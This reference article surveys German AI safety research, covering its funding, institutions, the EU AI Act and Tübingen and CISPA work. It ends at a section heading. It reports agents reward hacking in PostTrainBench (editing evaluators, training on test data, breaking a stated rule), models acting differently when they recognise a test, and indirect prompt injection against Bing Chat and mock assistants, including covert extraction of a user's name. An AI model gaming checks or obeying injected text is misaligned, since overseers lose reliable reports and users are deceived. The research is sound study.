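# AI safety research and advocacy in Germany

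## Who works on AI safety in Germany, and the institutions behind them

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. Germany has strong research in machine learning and computer security, much of it relevant to AI safety, and a far smaller community that worries mainly about the most advanced systems. Its digital-rights movement is older than either concern. In 2023 the federal government resisted binding rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, and in June 2026 it decided to set up its own AI safety institute.

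The German word *Sicherheit* means both "safety" and "security", so a German official who speaks of *KI-Sicherheit* may mean AI safety, AI security, or both. In English, AI security is a separate field that covers protecting AI systems from attackers and the threats that AI poses to national security.

### Three meanings of "safety"

If a company uses an AI system to rank job applications, a security researcher would ask whether an applicant can get a CV ranked first by hiding an instruction in white text on the CV's white background. In this attack, called prompt injection, the system follows text in the material it reads as if its user had given the order. A robustness researcher would ask whether small changes in a CV's wording affect the ranking. Both questions come from academic computer science, where a result is usually a working attack or a defence that withstands one.

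Digital-rights groups would ask whether the same system ranks women lower, where the applicants' data goes, and why nobody outside the company that sells it can inspect it. These groups include the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association founded in 1981, and AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that studies automated decisions. They work on discrimination, surveillance and corporate power, and in most of their cases the harm comes from a system that works as its owner intended.

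People who worry about catastrophic risk may have little interest in the CV sorter. They focus on much more capable systems, which could help someone build a biological weapon or pursue goals that people can no longer correct. Most of the harm they fear has not happened, so they have to argue from laboratory experiments and the pace of progress. Digital-rights critics reply that this focus draws attention away from harm that people suffer now. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research survey commissioned by the British government, describes the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that do not work and waiting for proof may leave people exposed.

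The boundaries between these camps shift. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio 2025) had chapters on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as on cyberattacks and loss of control. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped those four subjects and kept to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because a United Nations panel now covers the wider range. In thirteen months, the best-known international document with "AI safety" in its title moved much closer to the catastrophic-risk sense of the term. It still classes both everyday unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions, roughly as a robustness researcher would.

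### Where the researchers work

Germany is a federation of sixteen states, the *Länder*. The states run the universities, the schools and most of the police. The federal government conducts foreign policy and defence, makes most economic law and represents the country in Brussels. The two levels fund much of the country's research together. According to Bundesbericht Forschung und Innovation's *Coordination of joint funding*, an official account, most research outside the universities takes place at jointly funded institutions, chiefly those of four large organisations. DZHW, a centre for research on higher education, lists the basic grants that the two levels planned for 2024 in its table *Gemeinsame Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder 2023 und 2024*.

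| Organisation | What it does | Federation, € million | States, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Planck Society | Basic research, in institutes built around leading scientists | 1,246.2 | 964.9 |
| Helmholtz Association | Large centres with long-term missions | 3,575.2 | 421.1 |
| Fraunhofer Society | Applied research, much of it under contract to industry | 849.5 | 195.6 |
| Leibniz Association | Independent institutes in many fields | 783.6 | 639.9 |

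The split between federal and state funding affects who has influence. The federal government pays about nine tenths of Helmholtz's basic grant and a little over half of Max Planck's. CISPA, the Helmholtz centre for information security in Saarbrücken, is in one of the smallest states, but the federal government supplied €13.0 million of its €14.5 million in institutional funding in 2020, according to BMFTR's *Gemeinsame Forschungsförderung durch Bund und Länder (institutionelle Förderung)*. Tatsachen über Deutschland's *Non-university research* lists 18 centres and more than 43,000 staff for Helmholtz, and 85 institutes for Max Planck.

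The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) is separate from the four. It began in 1988 as a non-profit partnership of public bodies and companies, according to its *Company Profile*, and it does research and develops prototypes and patentable products. Its sites include Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen and Darmstadt.

DFKI is also one of six national competence centres for AI. Four of the others are based at universities, in Berlin, Munich, Tübingen and, jointly, Dresden and Leipzig. The fifth, the Lamarr Institute, is a partnership represented by Fraunhofer. These five moved from temporary to permanent funding on 1 July 2022. BMBF's *Artificial Intelligence* lists a federal contribution of up to €50 million a year for the five together, with up to €11 million in project funding for DFKI. The host states also contribute. The money supports AI research of every kind,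 including safety.

ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network with units in many countries. European machine-learning researchers started it in 2018, largely to keep talent from leaving for American companies. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen is a research institute in its own right, close to the university and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, and some scientists hold posts at more than one of the three.

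Among the federal ministries, the research ministry (BMBF until 2025, BMFTR since) provides most of the money. A digital ministry, created in 2025, handles the EU's AI Act. The interior ministry oversees the Federal Office for Information Security, and the economics ministry looks after industry. They often disagree, and Germany's position in Brussels is the compromise they reach.

### How an EU law comes about

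With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose an EU law. It sends its draft to the European Parliament, which voters elect, and to the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states. The Parliament and the Council each work out their own version. Negotiators from both then meet the Commission behind closed doors, in talks called trilogues, and both institutions vote on the resulting compromise.

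In the Council, a law normally needs the votes of 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A blocking minority must include at least four states. Germany has the largest population, but less than a fifth of the total, so it needs partners. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and Germany tends to abstain when its ministries cannot agree.

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, took more than three years, from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to June 2024. Amendments to it, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took less than a year. The Commission proposed them in November 2025, and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. The amendments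 changed the timetable for AI systems in high-risk uses and left the rules for general-purpose models in place.

The Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, without first becoming national law. Member states must still name market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce most of it.

### What the AI Act asks of model providers

The AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. In the 2023 debate, people called roughly the same thing a foundation model. The European Commission's first draft had no rules for such models. The rules were added after generative AI had spread, and Germany's government was among those that fought over their form. According to the Commission's guidance, they apply to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever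 the company is based.

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for every provider. A provider must keep technical documentation, including test results, ready for the authorities. It must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and makes the trained parameters public is exempt from the first two duties but not the other two.

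Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or effects are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would exceed that threshold in under twelve days. Computing power is a rough measure of danger because better methods get more out of the same computation, so the Commission may change the threshold.

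The open-source exception ends here, and the provider takes on further duties under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at the level of the whole EU;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, without undue delay;
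- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

A provider can show that it complies by following a code of practice. A provider that does not follow one has to demonstrate another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

This part of the Act addresses a concern of each of the three camps. Its legal definition of systemic risk covers both public security and fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence, manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. For security researchers, the Act requires adversarial testing and protection of the model itself. How much weight each item receives in practice depends on the AI Office.

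The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not punish a breach until a year later. It can now demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn from the market. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission describes technical talks with providers as its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, so fines may be rare. German authorities enforce the Act against many other AI systems, but not against the most advanced models.

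### The German contributors to the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* originated at the summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report. Independent experts write the text, senior advisers review it, and a panel with nominees from about 30 governments comments on drafts. The report recommends no policies. Five people at German institutions have worked on it, and its contributor lists give their roles.

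The series began in May 2024 with an interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). Two shorter updates appeared between the full editions of January 2025 and February 2026. One, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covers capabilities, and the other (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) covers safeguards.

| Edition | Daniel Privitera, KIRA | Philip Fox, KIRA | Maksym Andriushchenko, Tübingen | Bernhard Schölkopf, Tübingen | Antonio Krüger, DFKI |
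|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Lead writer | – | – | – | Germany's panel member |
| First full, January 2025 | Lead writer | Writing group | – | Senior adviser | Germany's panel member |
| Updates, October and November 2025 | "Interim Lead 2026" | Writing group | Writing group | Senior adviser | Germany's panel member |
| Second full, February 2026 | Special adviser to the chair | Core writer | Chapter lead | Senior adviser | Germany's panel member |

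KIRA is an independent think tank in Berlin. Privitera's role was largest at the start, when he was lead writer of the first two editions. He was an adviser for the third during its planning phase, from February to July 2025, and then a consultant to the team. Andriushchenko, whose role grew, was one of three chapter leads in 2026 and oversaw the sections on current and future capabilities, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs contribute to the International AI Safety Report 2026*. Unlike the other four, Krüger, who heads DFKI, was appointed by the German government, according to DFKI's *Erstes Key Update für den AI Safety Report*.

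A Berlin think tank, a machine-learning institute and a large applied research centre have all contributed to the same document since January 2025. This connects them only loosely, because the 2026 edition drew on more than 100 experts, and a panel member can comment on a draft without ever speaking to the people who wrote it. No contributor to either full edition lists CISPA as an affiliation, and neither AlgorithmWatch nor the Chaos Computer Club is among the civil-society organisations that reviewed them.

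In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), Krüger said that other major AI nations were a step ahead and that Germany needed a safety institute to monitor the technology and advise the federal government continuously. Four months later, the government decided to set one up.

The eleven cases that follow were chosen to cover all three camps and the ministries, companies and voters that the camps have tried to persuade.

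## Tübingen: machine learning researchers who turned to safety

Tübingen is a university town south of Stuttgart, in the state of Baden-Württemberg. Four institutions there share researchers, doctoral students and buildings, and a researcher may list three of them as affiliations on a machine-learning paper.

The University of Tübingen awards the degrees, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, which also has a site in Stuttgart, does basic research on learning and robotics. Together they run the Tübingen AI Center, one of the national competence centres for AI. The federal research ministry and the state pay the center nearly €20 million a year, according to the institute's *Permanent funding for AI competence centers in Germany*.

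The ELLIS Institute Tübingen started in July 2023 as a separate non-profit company, and most of its founding money is private. Hans-Werner Hector, a co-founder of the software company SAP, promised it €100 million over ten years through his foundation, and the state added €25 million, according to Cyber Valley's *First ELLIS Institute in Tübingen gets go-ahead*. The first four of up to 15 planned group leaders arrived that autumn, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH* (2023).

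All of this is part of Cyber Valley, a research alliance that scientific institutions and companies founded in 2016 with the state's support. By June 2024 the state had put more than €370 million into it, according to the science press service idw (2024). When politicians and scientists announced the ELLIS Institute, they talked mostly about the global competition for talent. Much of the safety work came later, through the people the institute hired.

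### Three research groups

Maksym Andriushchenko, a chapter lead for the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, came to safety from research on robustness. *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, a set of slides for a talk by Andriushchenko, describes a doctorate on robustness and generalisation, then two years on the safety of language models, and now work on the "science of AI safety". One slide shows how closely the two fields are related. An image classifier is 92% sure that a picture shows a cat, but after a tiny change to the picture, the classifier is 99% sure that it shows a vending machine. The safeguards of language models turned out to be similarly brittle, and by then hundreds of millions of people were using those models, some of which could operate a computer.

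Andriushchenko's group, AI Safety and Alignment, began work on 1 September 2025, according to Tübingen AI Center's *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*. It works on the alignment of autonomous agents (getting systems that act on their own to do what people want), evaluation, and informing the public about the most capable models. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *AI Safety and Alignment* lists only four doctoral students.

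Sahar Abdelnabi followed on 1 October 2025 from Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge. Her group, COMPASS, studies the security of agents and what happens when several of them work together or with people. She had earlier co-written the first paper to identify indirect prompt injection.

Jonas Geiping's group studies safety and efficiency together, including whether changes that make a model more efficient also make it less safe. Its topics include privacy and the watermarking of AI-generated text and images, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Safety- and Efficiency- aligned Learning*. Researchers in the cluster also develop attacks on language models to test their defences.

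The three taught a master's course called *AI Safety* together at the University of Tübingen in the summer of 2026, according to the course page. Their outside funding comes partly from American philanthropy. Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wendy Schmidt, lists Maksym Andriushchenko under its programme on the science of trustworthy AI and also supported a study from Geiping's group. Coefficient Giving, a funder with a long-standing interest in catastrophic AI risk, supports Andriushchenko too.

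### PostTrainBench: can AI agents train other AI models?

After its initial training, a language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers make it a better one through post-training, in which they show it good answers, reward it for correct ones and teach it to follow instructions. If AI agents could do this work alone, an AI company could automate an important part of its own research.

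*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI agents can post-train language models. An agent here is a language model with software that lets it run commands, write files and search the web. In each run, the agent has ten hours on a single H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) to improve a "base" model, one that has had no post-training, on one benchmark. It gets no starter code or training data, and it may not train on the test questions, change the evaluation program or start from any other model. Four small base models and seven benchmarks make 28 pairings. The leading agents attempted every pairing three times, for 84 runs each.

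In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, to write short Python functions. The base model solved none of 20 sample problems. The agent found a public set of programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove anything that resembled the test, and began training on 203,178 examples. This was far too many, and the training was only 38% complete when it hit a time limit after 5 hours and 43 minutes. With less than four hours left, the agent cut the set to 20,000 examples, finished the training, and fixed a missing configuration file that stopped the new model from loading. The model then solved 28.7% of the problems. A last round of training on 30,000 examples raised that to 37.3%. Fees for the agent came to $4.62 for the whole run.

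Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent across all pairings, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5%, and the versions their developers had post-trained and released scored 51.1%.

These averages depend on how much each benchmark counts. Rank and colleagues give each one the weight

weight = 1 / (official score − base score)

and then scale the seven weights so that they add up to 1. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, the official models scored 29.2 and the base models 1.7. The gap is 27.5, so the weight before scaling is 1/27.5, or 0.0364. On BFCL, a test of whether a model can issue correct commands to other software, the scores were 85.0 and 1.5. The gap is 83.5 and the weight 0.0120. A point gained on AIME therefore counts about three times as much as a point gained on BFCL.

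Each benchmark's weight multiplied by its gap is the same, about 6.2 points, so an agent gains as much by matching the official models on AIME as by matching them on BFCL. The overall score therefore measures how much of each gap an agent has closed, and Opus 4.6 closed 36% on average. The last column of the table, calculated from the published scores, shows how uneven its progress was across benchmarks.

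| Benchmark | Base models | Official models | Weight after scaling | Opus 4.6 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 29.2 | 22.7% | 5.0 | 12% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 36.2 | 22.5% | 25.5 | 61% |
| HealthBench-Easy (medical dialogue) | 9.5 | 43.3 | 18.4% | 18.8 | 28% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.8 | 71.5 | 10.6% | 24.7 | 20% |
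| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 20.4 | 87.0 | 9.4% | 41.0 | 31% |
| ArenaHard-Writing (creative writing) | 1.3 | 70.2 | 9.0% | 7.8 | 9% |
| BFCL (commands to software) | 1.5 | 85.0 | 7.5% | 75.9 | 89% |

BFCL alone supplied more than a third of the agent's total gain, despite having the smallest weight. Nearly a quarter came from GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, on which guessing would score 25%. The base models scored 8.5% because they often failed to give an answer in the required form, and ten hours of the agent's work raised them to about the level of chance.

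As a check, Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the base models' prompts without training the models, and the average score rose from 7.5% to 18.1%. Only five of the 22 agent set-ups they tested scored higher. They expected scores of up to about 30% to be fairly easy to reach, because an agent can get there by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers. Going further would probably take harder methods, such as learning from a stronger model or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Almost all the agents used only the simplest method, training on examples of good answers.

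Agents also sometimes beat the official version. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, against 67% for Google's release. Google's engineers had far more computing power, but they were building a general assistant, while the agent only had to raise the model's score on one test.

### Agents that broke the rules

Rank and colleagues found a good deal of reward hacking, which means raising a score by means that defeat the purpose of the task. In early trials, one agent edited the evaluation program to inflate its score, and another downloaded a finished assistant instead of training one. The researchers tightened the instructions and added a second AI system to inspect each run's code. They assigned the base model's score to any run that system flagged.

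In a later batch of agents, the judge flagged five for contamination, meaning that test material had got into the training data. Opus 4.6, the top scorer, received 12 of the 23 flags in its 84 runs, eight of them on the programming test. In one crude case, MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, loaded all 448 GPQA questions and repeated them ten times, noting in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. In cases that were harder to spot, Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model got wrong and wrote matching training examples, and once it renamed functions from the test but left their contents unchanged.

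Some violations look more like mistakes. Two and a half hours into a run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's paid API to produce training data. Around the seventh hour, after several failed attempts at training, it used the API for this anyway. Rank and colleagues think the rule was probably no longer in the text available to the model. The same agent often trained on BFCL's test questions because the public copy of the dataset labels them "train". Training on test questions spoils the result whatever the reason, but a clearer label might have prevented it.

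Rank and colleagues' broader conclusion is that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat, but their evidence is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second overall and was never flagged. Raw counts are also misleading, because Opus 4.6 had three times as many runs as agents such as MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5, and so more chances to be caught. A better-supported finding is that the best agent of early 2026 broke an explicit rule in about one run in seven without being prompted to.

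Even that rate depends on the judge, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed some violations and reported others that did not occur, but they give no error rate. Its instructions counted unclear overlap with the test as forbidden, yet also told it to return a clean verdict whenever the arguments against contamination outweighed those for it. It checked only for test data and forbidden models, not for misuse of a paid interface. The 89% result on BFCL came from the agent that had repeatedly trained on that benchmark's test questions, so the result is valid only if the judge was right to pass that run.

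GPT-5.1 Codex is also closely related to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, one of the agents it had to inspect. Several Tübingen researchers, including Geiping, had already studied this kind of problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much language models' mistakes overlap.

Simple agreement is a bad measure of this, because two accurate models agree whenever both are right. Two models that each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly will agree on about 81% of them even if their errors are unrelated. If they actually agree on 90%, the excess is about nine points. Goel and colleagues divide that excess by the largest excess possible, about 19 points here, which gives a similarity of 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Their full measure also uses the probability that each model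 gives to each answer.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" found that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. It also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The second result is more worrying for people who hope to use AI to supervise AI, because adding a second judge helps little if it has the same blind spots as the first.

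How far this applies to PostTrainBench is uncertain, because Goel and colleagues studied judges that grade answers, whereas the contamination judge inspects code for a specific offence. But OpenAI's GPT-5-mini also grades the medical and creative-writing benchmarks, which together make up more than a quarter of the overall score. Using judges from several companies and having people check a random sample of their verdicts would address most of the concern.

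### How the scores have moved

The figure of 23.2% is out of date. The version of *PostTrainBench* for ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, gives a best score of 27.9% in its abstract. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 468* that Claude Opus 5 had reached 34.1% and Claude Fable 5 41.8% by August 2026. Intology, a start-up that aims to automate research, got 44.7% from Opus 5 by running it inside its own system, Locus, and the Tübingen researchers verified the result. These scores are well above what an agent can reach by fixing the format of a model's answers.

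*TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, Alibaba and other institutions, reports scores averaged over all four base models. Its agents used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and reached 39.0%. The same model reached 31.7% in a standard coding tool, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 36.2%. TrainExplorer's agents scored 92.0 on BFCL, above the official models, but 11.4 on AIME, where the official models have 29.2. Another result, 37.8%, comes from a test of how much each part of the system contributed and covers only the smallest base model, Qwen3-1.7B.

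The same caution applies to Locus's score of 51.6%, which is not directly comparable with the official 51.1%. Locus achieved it with more than 4,000 hours of H100 time, on a variant Intology built without the ten-hour limit. Intology reports beating the official release of Qwen3-1.7B alone, while 51.1% is an average over four models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes the newsletter, guessed in August that agents would pass 51.1% on the standard test before the end of 2026.

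### NESSiE: tests that no model should fail

PostTrainBench is expensive to run. Rank and colleagues report that running Opus 4.6 once through the 28 pairings costs $600 to $750 in agent fees, plus up to $840 for the chip. By contrast, Johannes Bertram and Jonas Geiping built a safety test so simple that any failure is informative. *NESSiE* (Bertram and Geiping, 2026) gives language models 41 small tasks about keeping and sharing information.

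A typical task gives the model a secret word and a rule about who may have it. The task comes in two versions, one in which the user is entitled to the word and one in which they are not. The model passes only if it reveals the word in the first and withholds it in the second, so a model that always withholds the word scores zero, as does one that always reveals it. A short program checks whether the answer contains the word, so scoring doesn't need an AI judge.

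Bertram and Geiping repeated each conversation nine times. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, passing 95.2% of the tests. Google's newer Gemini 3 Flash passed 88.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 82.6%, and the old open-weight model Llama 2 7B passed 17.7%. Most of the models failed more often by leaking than by refusing. Qwen3 VL 32B was helpful in 99.7% of the cases that called for it and safe in only 62.7%.

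The models did worse when they had to do a little thinking before applying the rule, such as checking whether two words were anagrams. They also did worse when Bertram and Geiping inserted a conversation of about 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) on an unrelated subject between the rule and the request. The conversation wasn't meant to mislead, but the combined score of the models they tested this way fell by at least 15%. The models stayed as helpful as before but leaked more. This seems to be the most useful result in the paper, because an agent working on a long task collects far more than 2,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It also fits the run in which GPT-5.1 Codex Max broke a rule it had noted four and a half hours earlier.

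Bertram and Geiping call the test necessary but not sufficient, meaning that a model that fails should not be deployed, but a model that passes may still be dangerous. Running each of the 41 tasks nine times gives 369 attempts. If a model passed them all and the attempts were independent, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.8%, at 95% confidence. An agent with that rate would make about eight such errors in a thousand steps. Because the attempts repeat the same 41 tasks, a perfect score would show even less about other kinds of tasks, and none of the 41 involves an attacker.

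A low score shows that a model is unreliable, but not necessarily that it is unsafe. Claude models often failed because they would not take part in the exercise, which is annoying but hardly unsafe. GPT-5 models often failed because they wrote something like "I cannot tell you that the password is…" and then printed it, which is a real leak. Only the separate safety figure or the answers themselves show whether a model's unreliability is dangerous.

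Any such test also assumes that a model behaves the same way when it is not being tested. Abdelnabi examined this assumption with Ahmed Salem of Microsoft in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), shortly before her Tübingen group started. They identified the internal activity that accompanies recognising a test in open-weight models. Turning it up or down changed how readily the models complied with harmful requests. The size and direction of the effect differed between models, so testers cannot apply a standard correction. The problem is hard to avoid in a task as artificial as guarding a password from an imaginary user.

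### Whether measuring automated research speeds it up

PostTrainBench measures a skill that could help AI companies build stronger systems faster. Measuring a skill helps developers improve it, and some people who worry about catastrophic risk would prefer that nobody help them improve this one. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their work could advance both capabilities and safety.

Since publication, the benchmark has given two teams a common target and a way to advertise success, which lends this objection some support. Intology and the developers of TrainExplorer both used it to show that their systems were better at automating research. Locus raised Opus 5's score by more than ten points over an ordinary set-up, and TrainExplorer raised GLM-5.2's by seven.

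Rank and colleagues answer that open benchmarks make an informed discussion of AI's development possible. This is convincing for the large companies, whose agents were improving quickly anyway. The best score rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% with Opus 4.6 about half a year later, before the benchmark was public. Anthropic had already done its own evaluation of how much of a researcher's work Sonnet 4.5 could do. Without an external test, almost nobody outside the companies would know how fast the agents were improving. In the conference version, the researchers say they want to give "an early and honest signal". Clark argued similarly in *ImportAI 449* in March 2026 that such measurements help people understand whether AI systems might eventually build their own successors.

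The reply is weaker for start-ups and university groups, which cannot easily build such a test themselves, and the benchmark has probably sped up their work a little. But it has also helped safety. It exposed rule-breaking by ordinary commercial models on an ordinary task, which is better evidence than a staged demonstration. Some later developers have acted on this evidence. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) cites the Tübingen findings as the reason for the safeguards against contamination in all its reported runs.

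The balance would look better if the next version measured safety directly. Rank and colleagues say they could test whether agents hide backdoors in the models they train, evade oversight or pursue a concealed goal, and how well people can detect such behaviour. Andriushchenko means to continue in this area. He lists the risks of automating AI research first among his priorities for MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced ones, according to MATS's *Maksym Andriushchenko*. The same list includes the "science of post-training", which would be useful to anyone who wants to build better models.

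### Ties to industry

Cyber Valley's founders wanted university scientists and companies to work together, and the safety groups formed within that arrangement. Andriushchenko says in his Schmidt Sciences profile that he collaborates closely with industry and has helped look for weaknesses in models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Abdelnabi came from Microsoft. PostTrainBench has two co-authors from Thoughtful Lab, an AI laboratory that also funds the benchmark. A critic could reasonably ask whether people with these connections will publish results that hurt the companies, and whether the public's needs or the companies' interests will decide what they study.

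The record on the first point is reassuring. Rank and colleagues named Anthropic's best model as the agent with the most flags. Bertram and Geiping ranked the products of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by how often they failed at trivial tasks. Public money and Hector's gift also help, because a group leader with a secure budget can risk annoying a company. In his slides, Andriushchenko describes the special role of universities as providing an independent picture and working on longer-term problems.

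The second point is harder to settle, because unwelcome results do not show whether other questions were neglected. Both studies concern the reliability of advanced models and agents, which the companies also want to improve. Neither covers market power, surveillance or working conditions, which Germany's digital-rights groups would put first. Philanthropic funding does not correct for this, because Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences draw on fortunes made in the technology industry, and Coefficient Giving has its own strong views about which AI risks matter most.

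The Tübingen groups also depend on AI companies, whoever funds their research, because they can test the strongest models only while the companies sell or grant them access, on terms that the companies set. It therefore matters a great deal whether a company that gives researchers early access to a model can delay or veto publication, which a paper's list of funders does not show.

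## CISPA in Saarbrücken and other centres for secure and trustworthy AI

Sahar Abdelnabi worked at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a national research centre in Saarbrücken, before joining Microsoft and moving to Tübingen. CISPA's best-known contribution to AI safety concerns programs that follow instructions from a stranger, a problem security researchers already knew well from other software.

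### A security centre that took up AI

CISPA joined the Helmholtz Association in 2019, according to L3S, another German research centre. It covers six areas, from cryptography to how people behave when using secure systems, and expects to employ at least 1,000 people once it has finished growing, according to its factsheet *Cutting-Edge Research for a Secure Digital Future* (2025). In the same factsheet, CISPA claims first place in an international ranking for computer security and cryptography. An international panel reviewed the centre for Helmholtz in June 2025 and gave it the top mark on every criterion, according to Theobald's *CISPA Rated „Outstanding!“ in All Categories by International Review Panel* (2025).

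On top of the federal money, Saarland paid CISPA about €10 million in 2024, according to an entry in the federal lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), and about €12.5 million in 2025, according to a later version of that entry. For a small state, this funding is also industrial policy, since CISPA aims to drive structural change in the region and has supported more than 30 start-ups.

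Security researchers look for inputs that make a system do something its owner did not intend. By 2023 they had spent about a decade doing this to machine-learning systems, so language models were a natural next target. AI now takes up a large part of CISPA's work. The CISPA website lists 20 papers at the 2026 edition of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and 14 at that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. The centre is also recruiting group leaders in trustworthy AI, each with funding for three researchers. CISPA's *Tenure-Track Faculty in Trustworthy AI* lists "security, privacy, and safety of AI models and autonomous agents" first among its fields. Students in the region have a group called AI Safety Saarland.

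### Orders hidden in a web page

In early 2023 Microsoft connected a language model to its search engine, Bing. People already knew that a user could persuade a chatbot to break its rules. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker never uses the chatbot but writes something that it will later read. Abdelnabi was one of two lead authors, and the others worked at CISPA, Saarland University and the company sequire technology.

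The weakness comes from the way a language model takes in text. A conventional program can keep commands separate from data. For example, a programmer can pass a customer's name to a database in a field that is never treated as a command, even if the name looks like one. A language model has no such field. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and whatever the software has fetched from the web as a single sequence of text, from which it computes what should come next. Developers can mark where a fetched page begins and train the model to ignore any orders after that point. But the mark is also just text, and the training makes the model more likely to ignore those orders without guaranteeing that it will. Greshake and colleagues compared processing a stranger's text to running a stranger's program.

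They tested the idea on mock assistants, which they built on OpenAI's models and gave access to invented web pages, emails and contacts. They also tested it on Bing Chat, which could read the page a user had open in Microsoft's browser, and GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers.

| System | What the hidden text brought about | Limits of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | It steered users towards fraudulent links, gave false summaries and left out a newspaper as a source | The pages were files on the researchers' own computers |
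| Mock email assistant | It forwarded the hidden text to the user's contacts, as a computer worm would | The contacts and messages were invented |
| Mock assistant with a memory | It stored the hidden text and came under its influence again after a reset | The user had to ask about the earlier conversation |
| Mock assistant with web access | It fetched fresh orders from the attacker | The attacker's server was simulated |
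| GitHub Copilot | It changed the code it suggested | The effect was much weaker inside larger projects |

In the Bing tests, Bing Chat ended a conversation if the user typed a known trick for escaping its rules, but the same trick worked when it arrived through a web page. Microsoft was apparently filtering users' messages but paying little attention to the web content the model processed.

The attacker also had to supply very little. In one test, the hidden text told Bing Chat to get the user's real name without raising suspicion but gave no tactics, so the model devised its own. A researcher posing as a user asked about the weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about plans for the next day, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an "exclusive" community with a personal access code.

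Greshake and colleagues did not measure how often their attacks succeeded. They explained that conversations vary too much for a simple rate, and that Bing Chat was a changing product whose workings they could not see. They did report that many attacks worked on the first attempt, and they left their spelling mistakes in to show how little skill the attacks required. One working attack is enough to show a security researcher that a vulnerability exists, but a company deciding whether to give an assistant access to its customers' email would also want to know whether the attack works once in two attempts or once in ten thousand.

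### Defences, and why they fall short

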